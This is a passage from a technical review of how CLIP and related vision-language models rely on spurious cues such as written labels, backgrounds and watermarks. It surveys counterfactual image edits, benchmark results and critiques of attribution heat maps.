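These tests show that the heads account for much of the effect, but not that they recognize words. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, nTAS ranked the heads in almost the same order as before in ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.98) and in a similar order in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The selected heads therefore seem to respond to anything that looks like writing. In ViT-B/16, even replacing the text with a plain border gave a fairly good ranking, so some of its "text" heads may respond to borders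 in general.

Switching off a few heads also works less well in chatbots that give a language model all the image patches. Hufe and colleagues change only what reaches the class token, so text can still reach the language model through the patches. Liu and colleagues instead zero the selected heads' entire output in the image encoders of three chatbot families. Under attack, accuracy rose by about 1 to 3 points for Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL and hardly changed for InternVL3.5. For Gemma-3 12B, zeroing random heads worked about as well on all but the hardest questions.

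### When reading is the task

The same heads that cause CLIP to call an apple labeled "iPod" an iPod can help it identify a medicine from its packaging or a shop from its sign. Whether the written word is a shortcut depends on the task. A note stuck to an object is misleading when the task is to name the object, but a model that ignored text would be worse at finding a document by its title.

Hufe and colleagues measured how Dyslexify affects reading on IIIT5K, a collection of word images for which CLIP has to choose the correct word from a list. With the shorter list, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B and from 63.5% to 51.3% for ViT-H. Across all five models and both list lengths, accuracy fell by 8.6 to 30.5 points. ImageNet-100 hardly tests reading, so the loss of less than one point there does not reflect how much reading ability the models lost. Hufe and colleagues say their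 modified models are unsuitable for applications that require reading. Liu and colleagues did not measure this loss of reading ability.

Removing text from the training data involves a similar trade-off. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another vision-language model, on 3 million pairs and tested how often it ranked the right image first for a caption. Using only images without text, rather than random pairs, lowered accuracy from 56.3% to 31.8% on TextCaps, whose captions require reading. On MS-COCO, where reading matters little, accuracy rose slightly, from 48.9% to 50.0%. Training only on images with text raised accuracy on TextCaps to 70.1% but lowered it on MS-COCO to 42.9%.

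The adaptive method doesn't resolve this conflict. It changes nothing for most images without text, which protects clean accuracy, but it switches heads off when they respond strongly to text. A street sign and a misleading note can both trigger it, and the size of a head's output doesn't show whether the user wants the model to read the text.

A model used only to judge whether skin lesions are malignant has little to lose by ignoring text, because a word printed on the image is no evidence either way. Hufe and colleagues added misleading labels to skin images and tested WhyLesionCLIP, the skin-lesion model that Dreyer and colleagues had found to rely on red. On one melanoma dataset, the labels lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. With the text heads removed, accuracy was 81.4% on the altered images and 84.4% on the unaltered ones.

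## Changing the image to test the suspected cue

A counterfactual test edits the suspected cue in the image. Unlike switching off attention heads, it doesn't require access to the network or any idea of where the network processes the cue. But the edit nearly always changes more than the cue, so a careful test also has to measure the side effects.

Let $m(x)$ be the similarity of image $x$ with the correct class name minus its similarity with the main rival. CLIP prefers the correct class when this margin is positive. Suppose a photograph of an apple has a margin of 0.06 over "iPod". A note with "iPod" written on it lowers the margin to −0.03, and a blank note of the same size lowers it to 0.04. Covering part of the apple therefore accounts for 0.02 of the first note's 0.09 drop, and the word accounts for the other 0.07.

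### What else changes with the cue

Pasting a cue into a picture, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag, also hides whatever was underneath and can leave an unnatural edge. Generating the whole scene avoids the edge, but leaves no original to compare it with. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes generated images that prominently show an object together with a concept linked to another class. These images significantly lowered the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on ImageNet, which predicted classes absent from the picture. *ImageNet-D* (2024), a test set of generated objects, also lacks originals for comparison. It reduced CLIP's accuracy by 46.05%, but its images vary in background, texture and material, so the total doesn't show how much the background contributed.

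Masking removes a region instead of adding one. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that a mask cut exactly around an object leaves its outline, so a bird-shaped hole still looks like a bird. A rectangular mask hides the outline but also much of the background. Recolouring leaves all shapes intact, but it rarely affects the cue alone. When Dreyer and colleagues strengthened the red in skin photographs, they reddened the lesions too.

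Researchers can replace a background by cutting out the object and pasting it onto a new scene, or by using a generative model to redraw the surroundings. Cutting tends to include some of the old background or leave out part of the object. For this reason, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which uses images made this way for training, makes two masks per photograph, one to extract the object and one to clear the background. Generative models can distort what they draw. *ImageNet-E* (2023), a benchmark of edited photographs, includes failed examples in which the model drew people badly.

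*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) combines an image's CLIP representation with the embeddings of other scenes instead of editing pixels. The scenes can come from 800 photographs of places, other images in the batch, or 400 text descriptions written by a language model. This avoids drawing errors, but it assumes that object and scene are separable in CLIP's embedding space. If they aren't, the combined embedding may not correspond to any possible photograph.

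### Photographs of the cue without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues avoided editing by collecting real photographs that show a cue without its usual object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. If a classifier labels this photograph "hummingbird", the feeder alone was enough to produce the label. Background replacement instead tests whether the model can still recognise the object when the cue is gone. A model could pass one test and fail the other, for example by recognising polar bears against any background but also detecting them in empty snow.

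To find the cues, the team took a ResNet-50 that had been hardened against adversarial changes, meaning small alterations designed to fool a network. For each ImageNet class $k$, they split the score into components:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}$$

Each component captures one way the class's training images differ, and $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the component's contribution to the score. The team then started from a plain grey image and altered it to strengthen one component at a time. Strengthening one hummingbird component produced a feeder with no bird. The feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%. A researcher reviewed ten components per class, taking about 45 seconds for each class. After a colleague's check, 322 spurious components remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

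The team chose 100 of these cues and selected 75 photographs of each from OpenImages to make the Spurious ImageNet dataset. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the cue but not the object. The score is an AUROC, averaged over the 100 classes, that measures how well a model's predicted probability for a class separates ordinary test images of that class from the cue-only photographs. A model that ignores the cues should score 1. The final training stage for every model in this table used ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

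| Model | Earlier training | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | none | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L, 224 pixels | CLIP on LAION-2B | 0.858 |
| ConvNeXt-L, 384 pixels | CLIP on LAION-2B | 0.879 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 0.910 |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 0.850 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 0.917 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | CLIP on LAION-2B | 0.912 |

CLIP pretraining helped the ConvNeXt-L, but less than pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has its own classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders. These results concern classifiers built on CLIP and are weak evidence about zero-shot CLIP, because a model can relearn the cue during the final training on ImageNet. The score of the ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k fell from 0.943 to 0.910 after that training.

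The scores also depend on how the team chose the photographs. A photograph qualified only if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers got it wrong, which makes the set harder for those four and probably for models like them. The 1,000 ImageNet classes don't include bird feeders, so "hummingbird" may be the closest available answer for a photograph of a feeder alone. The photographs of bees on a feeder are more convincing, because the classifiers answered "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

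*Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) proposes extending the collection by generating cue-only images instead of searching for them. *SpurLens* (2025) looks for spurious cues in multimodal language models. It uses the same 100 classes, with 32 candidate cues per class suggested by GPT-4. The strongest cue often differed between models. For the tench, a fish, it was a net for Qwen2-VL and a fishing rod for LLaVA 1.6.

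### COVAR: the same object in twenty places

COVAR, short for "controlled variants", is the largest set of edited images for testing CLIP's use of backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* introduced it along with the region-blocking method CCI. The researchers took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes, such as zebras and dishwashers, and used the image editor Emu2 to place each object in 20 settings, including a railway track, a beach, a living room and a city at night. They then made 11 further versions of each of the resulting 33,000 images: four scales, two viewpoints, horizontal and vertical flips, a shift, a crop and a rotation. This brought the full set to 396,000 images.

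CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 percentage points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs when choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet class names. Its accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. The pattern was broadly similar in other CLIP models, with exceptions such as barn spiders, for which accuracy fell by about 20% with ViT-B/16 and about 80% with OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

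The next table ranks the further changes. Each was made in addition to replacing the background, so the first row is the baseline for the others. The averages cover all 18 models tested, and the last column shows the average share of errors that CCI attributed to the background.

| Change | Accuracy, OpenAI ViT-B/16 | Average accuracy, 18 models | Errors credited to background |
|---|---|---|---|
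| New background only | 52.2% | 59.0% | 18.5% |
| Crop | 54.8% | 59.9% | 15.7% |
| Horizontal flip | 52.3% | 58.5% | 16.2% |
| Shift | 51.7% | 58.4% | 16.0% |
| Rotation | 42.6% | 51.3% | 17.6% |
| Vertical flip | 35.2% | 43.2% | 17.5% |
| Scale | 25.0% | 31.1% | 35.1% |
| Viewpoint | 26.1% | 29.7% | 19.6% |

*Concept Regions Matter* calls scale the most challenging change. That is true for ViT-B/16, but a new viewpoint reduced accuracy more in 12 of the 18 models. Rotation, which the paper describes as minor, lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 by almost 18 points. Scale stands out because it roughly doubled the share of errors attributed to the background. It also affected every class. Accuracy on zebras, for instance, fell by about 5% on average under the other changes and by almost 30% under scale.

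The scale result needs careful reading because the objects take up so little of the enlarged images. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, drew extra scenery around each photograph, enlarging the canvas by a factor of up to eight. If that factor refers to width, an object that filled a fifth of the photograph fills only 0.3% of the largest image, less than one of ViT-B/16's 196 patches. If it refers to area, the object covers about five patches. When an object is barely detectable, the surroundings provide most of the remaining evidence, and relying on them may give the model its best prediction.

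These are the results for each model, in percent. The last two columns again give the share of errors attributed to the background. A number after a comma is the image width in pixels, given only when it isn't 224. SigLIP models use a different contrastive loss from CLIP's.

| Model | Training data | New background | Viewpoint | Scale | Average of all eight sets | Background errors, new background | Background errors, scale |
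|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14, 378 | DFN-5B | 65.2 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 15.9 | 30.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 63.2 | 35.9 | 38.2 | 54.5 | 16.2 | 29.4 |
| SigLIP2 SO/14 | WebLI | 63.3 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 54.3 | 25.3 | 42.3 |
| SigLIP2 B/16, 512 | WebLI | 64.9 | 30.5 | 36.4 | 54.2 | 20.3 | 39.3 |
| SigLIP2 B/16, 384 | WebLI | 64.1 | 31.0 | 37.8 | 53.9 | 19.8 | 36.8 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 52.5 | 17.8 | 32.7 |
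| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 30.3 | 32.6 | 51.6 | 15.7 | 30.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2 | 30.1 | 31.0 | 50.0 | 16.4 | 33.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 49.8 | 16.9 | 35.5 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 | OpenAI | 57.6 | 27.3 | 31.8 | 49.1 | 15.3 | 28.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 59.1 | 28.0 | 31.1 | 48.3 | 15.7 | 29.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 47.2 | 17.1 | 30.1 |
| SigLIP B/16, 256 | WebLI | 57.5 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 46.6 | 16.5 | 33.6 |
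| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 14.2 | 30.5 |
| ViT-B/32, 256 | DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 28.5 | 24.2 | 44.5 | 23.6 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP2 B/32, 256 | WebLI | 54.8 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 45.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2 | 26.1 | 25.0 | 42.5 | 15.6 | 33.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9 | 21.8 | 22.1 | 36.4 | 14.0 | 38.2 |

Larger models were generally more accurate, but the background's share of their errors was not clearly smaller. The researchers also conclude that curated training data and smaller patches reduce reliance on the background, but the table only partly supports this. Among the ViT-L/14 models, those trained on DataComp-1B and on OpenAI's data had nearly the same shares. With new backgrounds, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 had a slightly lower share than its ViT-B/16, despite its larger patches.

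### Many lost points, few background errors

The COVAR results seem to contradict the maps. Replacing the background lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by almost 24 points, yet CCI attributed only 15.6% of the model's errors on those images to the background. The model got 47.8% of the images wrong, so the errors attributed to the background affected about 7.5% of all the images.

A rough calculation breaks down the other new errors by type. The accuracy drop implies that ViT-B/16 misclassified about 24% of the original photographs. On ImageNet as a whole, CCI attributed 9.1% of errors to the background, and 46.6% were confusions between similar-looking classes. If those shares also hold for COVAR's 33 classes, background errors rose from about 2% of images to 7.5%, confusions between similar classes from about 11% to 21%, and the remaining errors from about 11% to 19%. Most of the added errors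 therefore count as foreground errors, although the editor was instructed to change only the background.

One explanation is that the editor also changed the foreground. Emu2 was instructed to keep it intact, but may not have done so. Participants in *Concept Regions Matter*'s user study also rated how well the edited images preserved the object, and the average was 4.86 out of 5, so gross damage is unlikely. But people may not notice a slight loss of detail in a lizard's scales, which could make CLIP confuse two similar lizards.

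The wrong answers offer another check, because errors in drawing the images would not alone push predictions towards things that belong in the new setting. On railway tracks, the most common predictions included "bullet train" and "freight car". Neither is among the 33 classes, so every such answer was a mistake, and the tracks are the obvious cause. The researchers list similar pairings for other settings, such as "Arabian camel" in the desert, but those are weaker evidence. COVAR's desert images include 50 real camels, which CLIP may have recognised.

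The new scenes, such as a stove in the ocean or a submarine in a living room, are also rare in real photographs, so the 24-point loss doesn't predict how often backgrounds mislead CLIP in practice. On NICO, a collection of real photographs of objects in varied contexts, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 88.36% and fell far below that for only a few combinations, such as cars in water (about 30%). NICO is easier than ImageNet because it has far fewer classes, but the result suggests that part of COVAR's loss comes from how unusual its scenes are.

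Small contributions from the background could also change close decisions, as the snow did in the husky example. *Concept Regions Matter* shows a barn spider that CLIP recognises in one setting but labels a crab on a beach. Suppose that in a garden the similarity with "barn spider" is 0.28, with 0.24 from the animal and 0.04 from the garden, while "crab" gets 0.25 from the animal's legs and body. On the beach, "barn spider" loses the garden's 0.04 and "crab" gains 0.03 from the sand, so "crab" scores higher, by 0.28 to 0.24. A map for "crab" would attribute only 11% of the similarity to the beach, so this would again count as a foreground error.

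More than half of the shift towards "crab" came from removing the garden. An attribution map of the beach picture can't show this effect because the garden isn't in that picture. The effect of losing the original background would explain the rise in confusions between similar classes, where decisions are closest. It also fits *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), which found that with only "spider" and "crab" as options, CLIP classified about 42% of spiders on beaches correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing.

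Finally, the sorting rule assigns each error to a single region. Suppose for simplicity that an error goes to whichever region has more than half of the map's weight. A background share of 15.6% could then come from maps that put, on average, anywhere from about 8% to 58% of their weight on the background, so the rule could hide a good deal of the background's influence. Dividing each error between the regions would remove this uncertainty, but it wouldn't resolve the contradiction, because the beach would still be assigned only 11% of the spider error.

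Close decisions are the most convincing of the three explanations because they predict both the extra confusions and the low background share on the maps. However, slight damage to the objects could produce the same figures. COVAR's images can help distinguish the two explanations because the editor also put polar bears in new snowy landscapes and zebras on new savannas. If CLIP is as accurate on those images as on the original photographs, the editing did little harm, and the accuracy lost on the other edited images comes from the setting.

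### Counterexamples made to order

All these tests start with a cue that someone already suspects. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) instead use the classifier's behaviour to determine the edit. A diffusion model alters an image as little as possible until the classifier's prediction changes. If a smile detector's prediction changes when a copyright tag fades but the mouth stays the same, the detector was using the tag as a shortcut. This method can expose cues that an attribution map would miss, such as an object's size or the absence of a feature.

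A "teacher" then compares the two images and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image goes into the training data with its original label. Bender and colleagues retrain the classifier on the enlarged data and repeat the process. The teacher can be a person, a mask of the relevant region or an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation.

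They tested the method on five tasks:

- Squares: judging the brightness of a square when the background brightness usually matches it.
- Smiles: recognising smiles when a copyright tag usually goes with them.
- Hair: recognising blond hair when few blond people in the data are men.
- Tumours: finding cancer cells when the hospital predicts the diagnosis.
- Follicles: telling two stages of rat ovarian follicles apart by their cell layers, when size alone gives the right answer for 82% of the images.

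The table shows the average accuracy over four groups, formed by class and by presence of the cue, so guessing would score 50%. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer with more weight on rare groups. RR-ClArC penalises the model for using a known cue.

| Method | Squares | Smiles | Hair | Tumours | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
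| Deep feature reweighting | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Generated counterexamples | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

Generated counterexamples did best on four of the five tasks, though only by 1.6 points on hair. They can also help when the training data contains no exceptions to the correlation, where the other two methods don't apply. Bender and colleagues say that their method was at a disadvantage because its competitors received perfect group labels. But most of their experiments used the oracle, which had a considerable advantage too because it had learned from data without the correlation. They tried a human teacher only on the squares, where it also improved the classifier. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance, so the benefit came from the teacher's judgement and not merely from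 having more images.

The method also depends heavily on the image generator. Accuracy on tumours was 78.7% with the newest generator, but stayed at or fell below 55.3% with three older ones.

Most of the classifiers were ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, and none used a vision-language encoder. The only large pretrained encoder was UNI, a model for pathology images. On the tumour task, the counterexamples raised accuracy by 23.4 points for the ResNet-18, but by only 4.6 points for a linear classifier on frozen UNI features and 2.7 points when the team fine-tuned UNI as well. Bender and colleagues leave multimodal data to future work.

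## Do attribution methods find shortcuts that are known to be there?

Most of the shortcuts described so far were found in models whose behaviour nobody knew in advance. When a heat map or a component pointed to a logo, researchers could test whether the model relied on the logo, but they couldn't count the shortcuts the method had missed. For that, they need models with a known shortcut. They run the method without giving it, or the person using it, any information about the shortcut, and count how often the shortcut is found.

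Tests of attribution methods also need models without the shortcut, because a method that flags every model will catch all those that have it. Suppose 10 of 100 models rely on a watermark, and a method flags 9 of those 10 but also 27 of the other 90. Its hit rate is 90%, but only 9 of the 36 models it flags, or 25%, rely on the watermark.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers that relied on a known shortcut and classifiers that did not. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and created the shortcut by adding a cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class. To check whether a model had learned the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They treated a model as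 relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% did. Researchers working with contrastive models have so far tested more thoroughly whether attribution methods find shortcuts that are present than whether they falsely report shortcuts that are absent.

### Searching fine-tuned CLIP models

Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RAVL*, tested a method that searches a labelled dataset for image features that mislead a fine-tuned vision-language model. They fine-tuned CLIP on datasets in which a red rectangle usually appeared with one digit or one item of clothing, and on sets of MS-COCO photographs in which one kind of object usually appeared with another, such as people with couches. The test images didn't have these correlations.

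The test included only models that had clearly learned the shortcut. For people and couches, a model's accuracy had to be more than 10 percentage points lower on couches without people than on couches with them, and people had to lower its accuracy on some other class by more than 10 points. Both drops had to appear in all three training runs. 654 models qualified. The team's figures imply that it trained 3,720, and that about half of the models with red rectangles qualified but only 12% of those trained on photographs.

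RaVL cuts each test image into regions and groups similar regions into clusters, such as flowers or butterflies. For each cluster, it then finds the region most similar to the wrong answer in each image CLIP misclassified. If CLIP calls a bird on a flower a butterfly, and the flower is the region most similar to "butterfly", the error counts toward the flower cluster's share of errors. RaVL drops any cluster whose share is below 25% in every class.

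It ranks the remaining clusters by how much accuracy differs between images with and without the feature:

$$G=\sum_y w_y\,\lvert p_y^{\text{in}}-p_y^{\text{out}}\rvert,\qquad w_y=\frac{2\min(n_y^{\text{in}},\,n_y^{\text{out}})}{n_y^{\text{in}}+n_y^{\text{out}}}$$

$p_y^{\text{in}}$ is the accuracy on the $n_y^{\text{in}}$ images of class $y$ that contain the feature, and "out" marks the images without it. The weight $w_y$ reduces the influence of classes where these two groups differ greatly in size. Suppose 80 of 100 butterfly images have flowers, and accuracy is 95% with them and 55% without. The weight is 0.4, so butterflies add 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16. If 50 of 100 bird images have flowers, and accuracy is 60% with them and 90% without, the weight is 1 and birds add 0.30, for a total of 0.46.

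To score the methods, the researchers took the ten highest-ranked regions for each model and counted how many contained the planted feature. The table shows the average percentage. The columns to the right include only models with larger accuracy gaps, meaning stronger shortcuts.

| Method | Gap over 10 points (654 models) | Over 20 (369) | Over 30 (234) | Over 40 (168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaVL | 61.8 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
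| Spurious-Aware Detection | 20.0 | 25.3 | 32.1 | 42.0 |
| Random order | 21.2 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 12.5 |
| Domino | 17.1 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| George | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| Distilling Failures | 20.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

RaVL did far better than the other methods, but its headline improvement of 191% over "the closest baseline" is measured against random order, which beat all four earlier methods on the full set. Three of those methods look for groups of misclassified images, and the team had to adapt them to regions. The fourth, Spurious-Aware Detection, already worked with regions, so it is the fairest comparison. RaVL's score was about twice that method's on the strongest shortcuts and three times overall.

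The conditions also favoured a high score. Every method received the correct boxes around objects in the photographs, but a user would normally have to estimate these boxes. The researchers selected models by their accuracy gaps, and RaVL ranks features by accuracy gaps on the same images. Photographs were harder than the average suggests, and RaVL scored 46.0% on them for CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder. The evaluation has no false-alarm rate because the researchers discarded the models that hadn't learned the shortcut.

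Varma and colleagues then applied RaVL to 12 ready-made models and took the nonzero $G$ in every case as evidence that all of them had learned spurious correlations. The lack of a false-alarm rate matters here because $G$ adds up absolute differences, so chance alone makes it positive. These chance differences could be large in their scene dataset, which had only 50 test images per class.

Individual findings are more informative. CLIP ViT-B/16 recognised 79.4% of fast food restaurants with a shop sign in view and 31.2% of those without. PubMedCLIP recognised an enlarged heart in 35.3% of X-rays with metal clothing clips and 20.0% of those without. (The paper also gives 14.0% for all X-rays with an enlarged heart, which should lie between the other two figures, so the X-ray result needs checking.)

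As a remedy, RaVL fine-tunes the model with a loss that pushes the flagged regions away from the class names. In cases where the search had worked well, this raised worst-group accuracy to 40.8%, compared with 37.7% for the best alternative.

### Ranking concepts in medical models

RaVL looks for features in a particular region, so it isn't designed to find cues such as overall brightness. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), Janizek, Lateef and colleagues search for concepts instead. They examine two versions of OpenFlamingo, a model that gives text answers to questions about images. Unlike CLIP, OpenFlamingo isn't trained to match images with captions, but the method uses a contrastive model, OpenCLIP, to label the images.

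OpenCLIP first rates how similar each image is to each word in a long list, such as the 20,000 most common English words plus medical terms. For each word, a linear regression then predicts these ratings from OpenFlamingo's internal vectors for the same images. The regression weights, scaled to length one, give a direction $v_k$ for the concept. The concept's importance is the average slope of the model's answer along this direction:

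$$\psi_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla S(a_i)\cdot v_k$$

$S$ is the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant", and $a_i$ is the internal vector for image $i$. A positive score means that strengthening the concept makes the answer more likely. The researchers repeated the calculation on resampled sets of images and kept the concepts whose average score differed significantly from zero. These tests overstate significance, because taking more resamples lowers the p-value without adding any new images.

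For skin lesions, the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin), but the images that most activated these concepts showed blue or purple ink. Dermatologists often mark a lesion with ink before a biopsy, so the ink shows that a doctor was already suspicious. When the prompt included example images with diagnoses, the ink concepts were no longer significant for lighter skin but remained significant for darker skin.

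Janizek and colleagues tested this by drawing four purple dots on generated pictures of plain skin. As predicted, the dots affected the answer for darker skin whether or not the prompt included examples, but for lighter skin only when it didn't. Other concepts, such as "neck" and "hair", suggested that a face or scalp in the picture lowered the probability of "malignant", and generated images confirmed this. None of these images contained a lesion, so the tests show that the cues affect the answer but not how often they cause a wrong diagnosis. On chest X-rays, the method found a concept called "wiring" that responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

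#### A correlation that reverses

In an auditor's images, a cue may correlate with the disease even though the model doesn't use the cue. If a hospital puts a certain marker on most of its pneumonia X-rays, the model's correct answers will correlate with the marker, so a method that only compares image features with the model's answers will report the marker as important.

Janizek and colleagues simulated this problem with simple shapes. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo to label images "positive" or "negative". One feature, such as a square, appeared in every positive image and no negative ones. A second feature, such as a circle, appeared in 10% of the positive training images and 90% of the negative ones. In the audit images, they reversed the second feature's correlation with the label, putting it in 80% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones.

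Visual concept ranking gave the reversed feature the expected negative score in 92% of 60 trials, while a method that used only correlations did so in 18%. Both methods scored the other feature correctly at least 98% of the time. This is good evidence that the ranking reflects the model and not just the audit images.

This test is weaker evidence about false alarms. The reversed feature had predicted "negative" in training, so the model could have learned to use it, and the scoring was based on the assumption that it did. A better test would use a feature unrelated to the label in training and count how often the method flagged it.

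In another experiment, the team compared the scores with the measured effect of each feature. The two agreed fairly well for six of the eight pairs of features (r > 0.6), but not for the two position pairs, left or right and top or bottom. This gap matters because position was one of the shortcuts in Geirhos and colleagues' star and moon example.

### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

A more basic problem is that some heat maps barely depend on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that explains what the network learned should change as this happens. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed nearly the same. Some of them looked much like the output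 of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values became scrambled almost immediately, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible. A person could easily have mistaken the map for an explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the images. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its map for a random network looked different. But passing such a check shows only that a map changes with the network's weights, which it can do without revealing a shortcut.

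In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps directly on known shortcuts, including hospital tags. When they knew the cue and examined images that contained it, the maps could show that a model relied on a visible tag or stripes, but they worked less well for a blurred background. The maps could also give false alarms, highlighting a cue that a clean model didn't use.

The researchers compared the maps of clean and shortcut-using models on images without the cue, to imitate an analyst who doesn't know what the cue is. None of the methods reliably revealed the difference between the models. This is partly unavoidable, since a map can't highlight a cue that isn't in the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues could find the copyright tag only because some of the horse pictures had one.

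The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. None of the explanations helped people detect a shortcut they hadn't been warned about. When people had been warned, only a method that tests named concepts helped, and only when the cue was visible. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

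#### Salient or informative?

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) challenge the copyright-tag example. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

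The networks trained on the first version used the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on images like those they were trained on, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 in both tests.

The heat maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods, including two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), with the settings used in the copyright-tag study. All five gave the watermarked area about twice as much importance per pixel as the image as a whole, whichever data the network was trained on. The watermarked area's importance was highest for networks trained without watermarks.

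The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the watermark had been informative in training, rather than equally common in both classes, explained only 2% to 3%, which is at most about a tenth of the variation that the watermark's presence leaves unexplained.

The study also used only the absolute values of the attributions, so it could not distinguish evidence for "dog" from evidence for "cat". Signed maps might separate the networks better. But someone checking a heat map for a suspicious bright spot would probably draw the same conclusion about all three kinds of network.

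#### A map in the right place

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, question the practice of judging a map by whether it highlights the right object. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify brain tumours in MRI scans, with and without an extra loss that makes the heat map move with the image when it is flipped or cropped. (The loss is called contrastive, but it compares heat maps, not images with captions.)

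With the extra loss, the map's highest point was inside the tumour in 36.0% of scans, compared with 27.2% without it. Of three measures of faithfulness, insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion got worse, from 0.36 to 0.41, and the third stayed at 0.57. These changes are no larger than the variation between splits of the data, so they don't show that faithfulness improved or got worse.

Earlier researchers had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. An attribution map that moves onto the tumour may therefore look more convincing while the network still uses a shortcut elsewhere. The same caution applies to Moeller and colleagues' test of whether CLIP's attributions fell inside the box around an object.

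### How far the objections apply to CLIP

All four critiques are based on tests of ordinary classifiers, not contrastive models. The 2018 study used Inception v3 and smaller networks, the 2022 study used a ResNet-50 and a small convolutional network, Clark and colleagues used one convolutional design, and Akter and colleagues used a single ResNet-50.

There is some evidence that attribution methods also fail to reveal known shortcuts in contrastive vision-language models. Palepu and Beam's CLIP-style X-ray models had similar attribution maps with and without the planted shortcut, so an analyst comparing the maps would have missed it.

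Pairwise attribution may have the same problem, because BiLRP multiplies ordinary LRP maps, and LRP is one of the methods that highlighted uninformative watermarks. But the logos' conspicuousness alone can't explain Kauffmann and colleagues' truck example, in which BiLRP highlighted the logos in the same two photographs for CLIP but not for two other encoders. One pair of photographs is weak evidence, but the team's test with added logos gave a consistent result.

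Dreyer and colleagues used attribution to components to find over 220 failure cases. They didn't start with a set of known shortcuts, so nobody knows how many the search missed.

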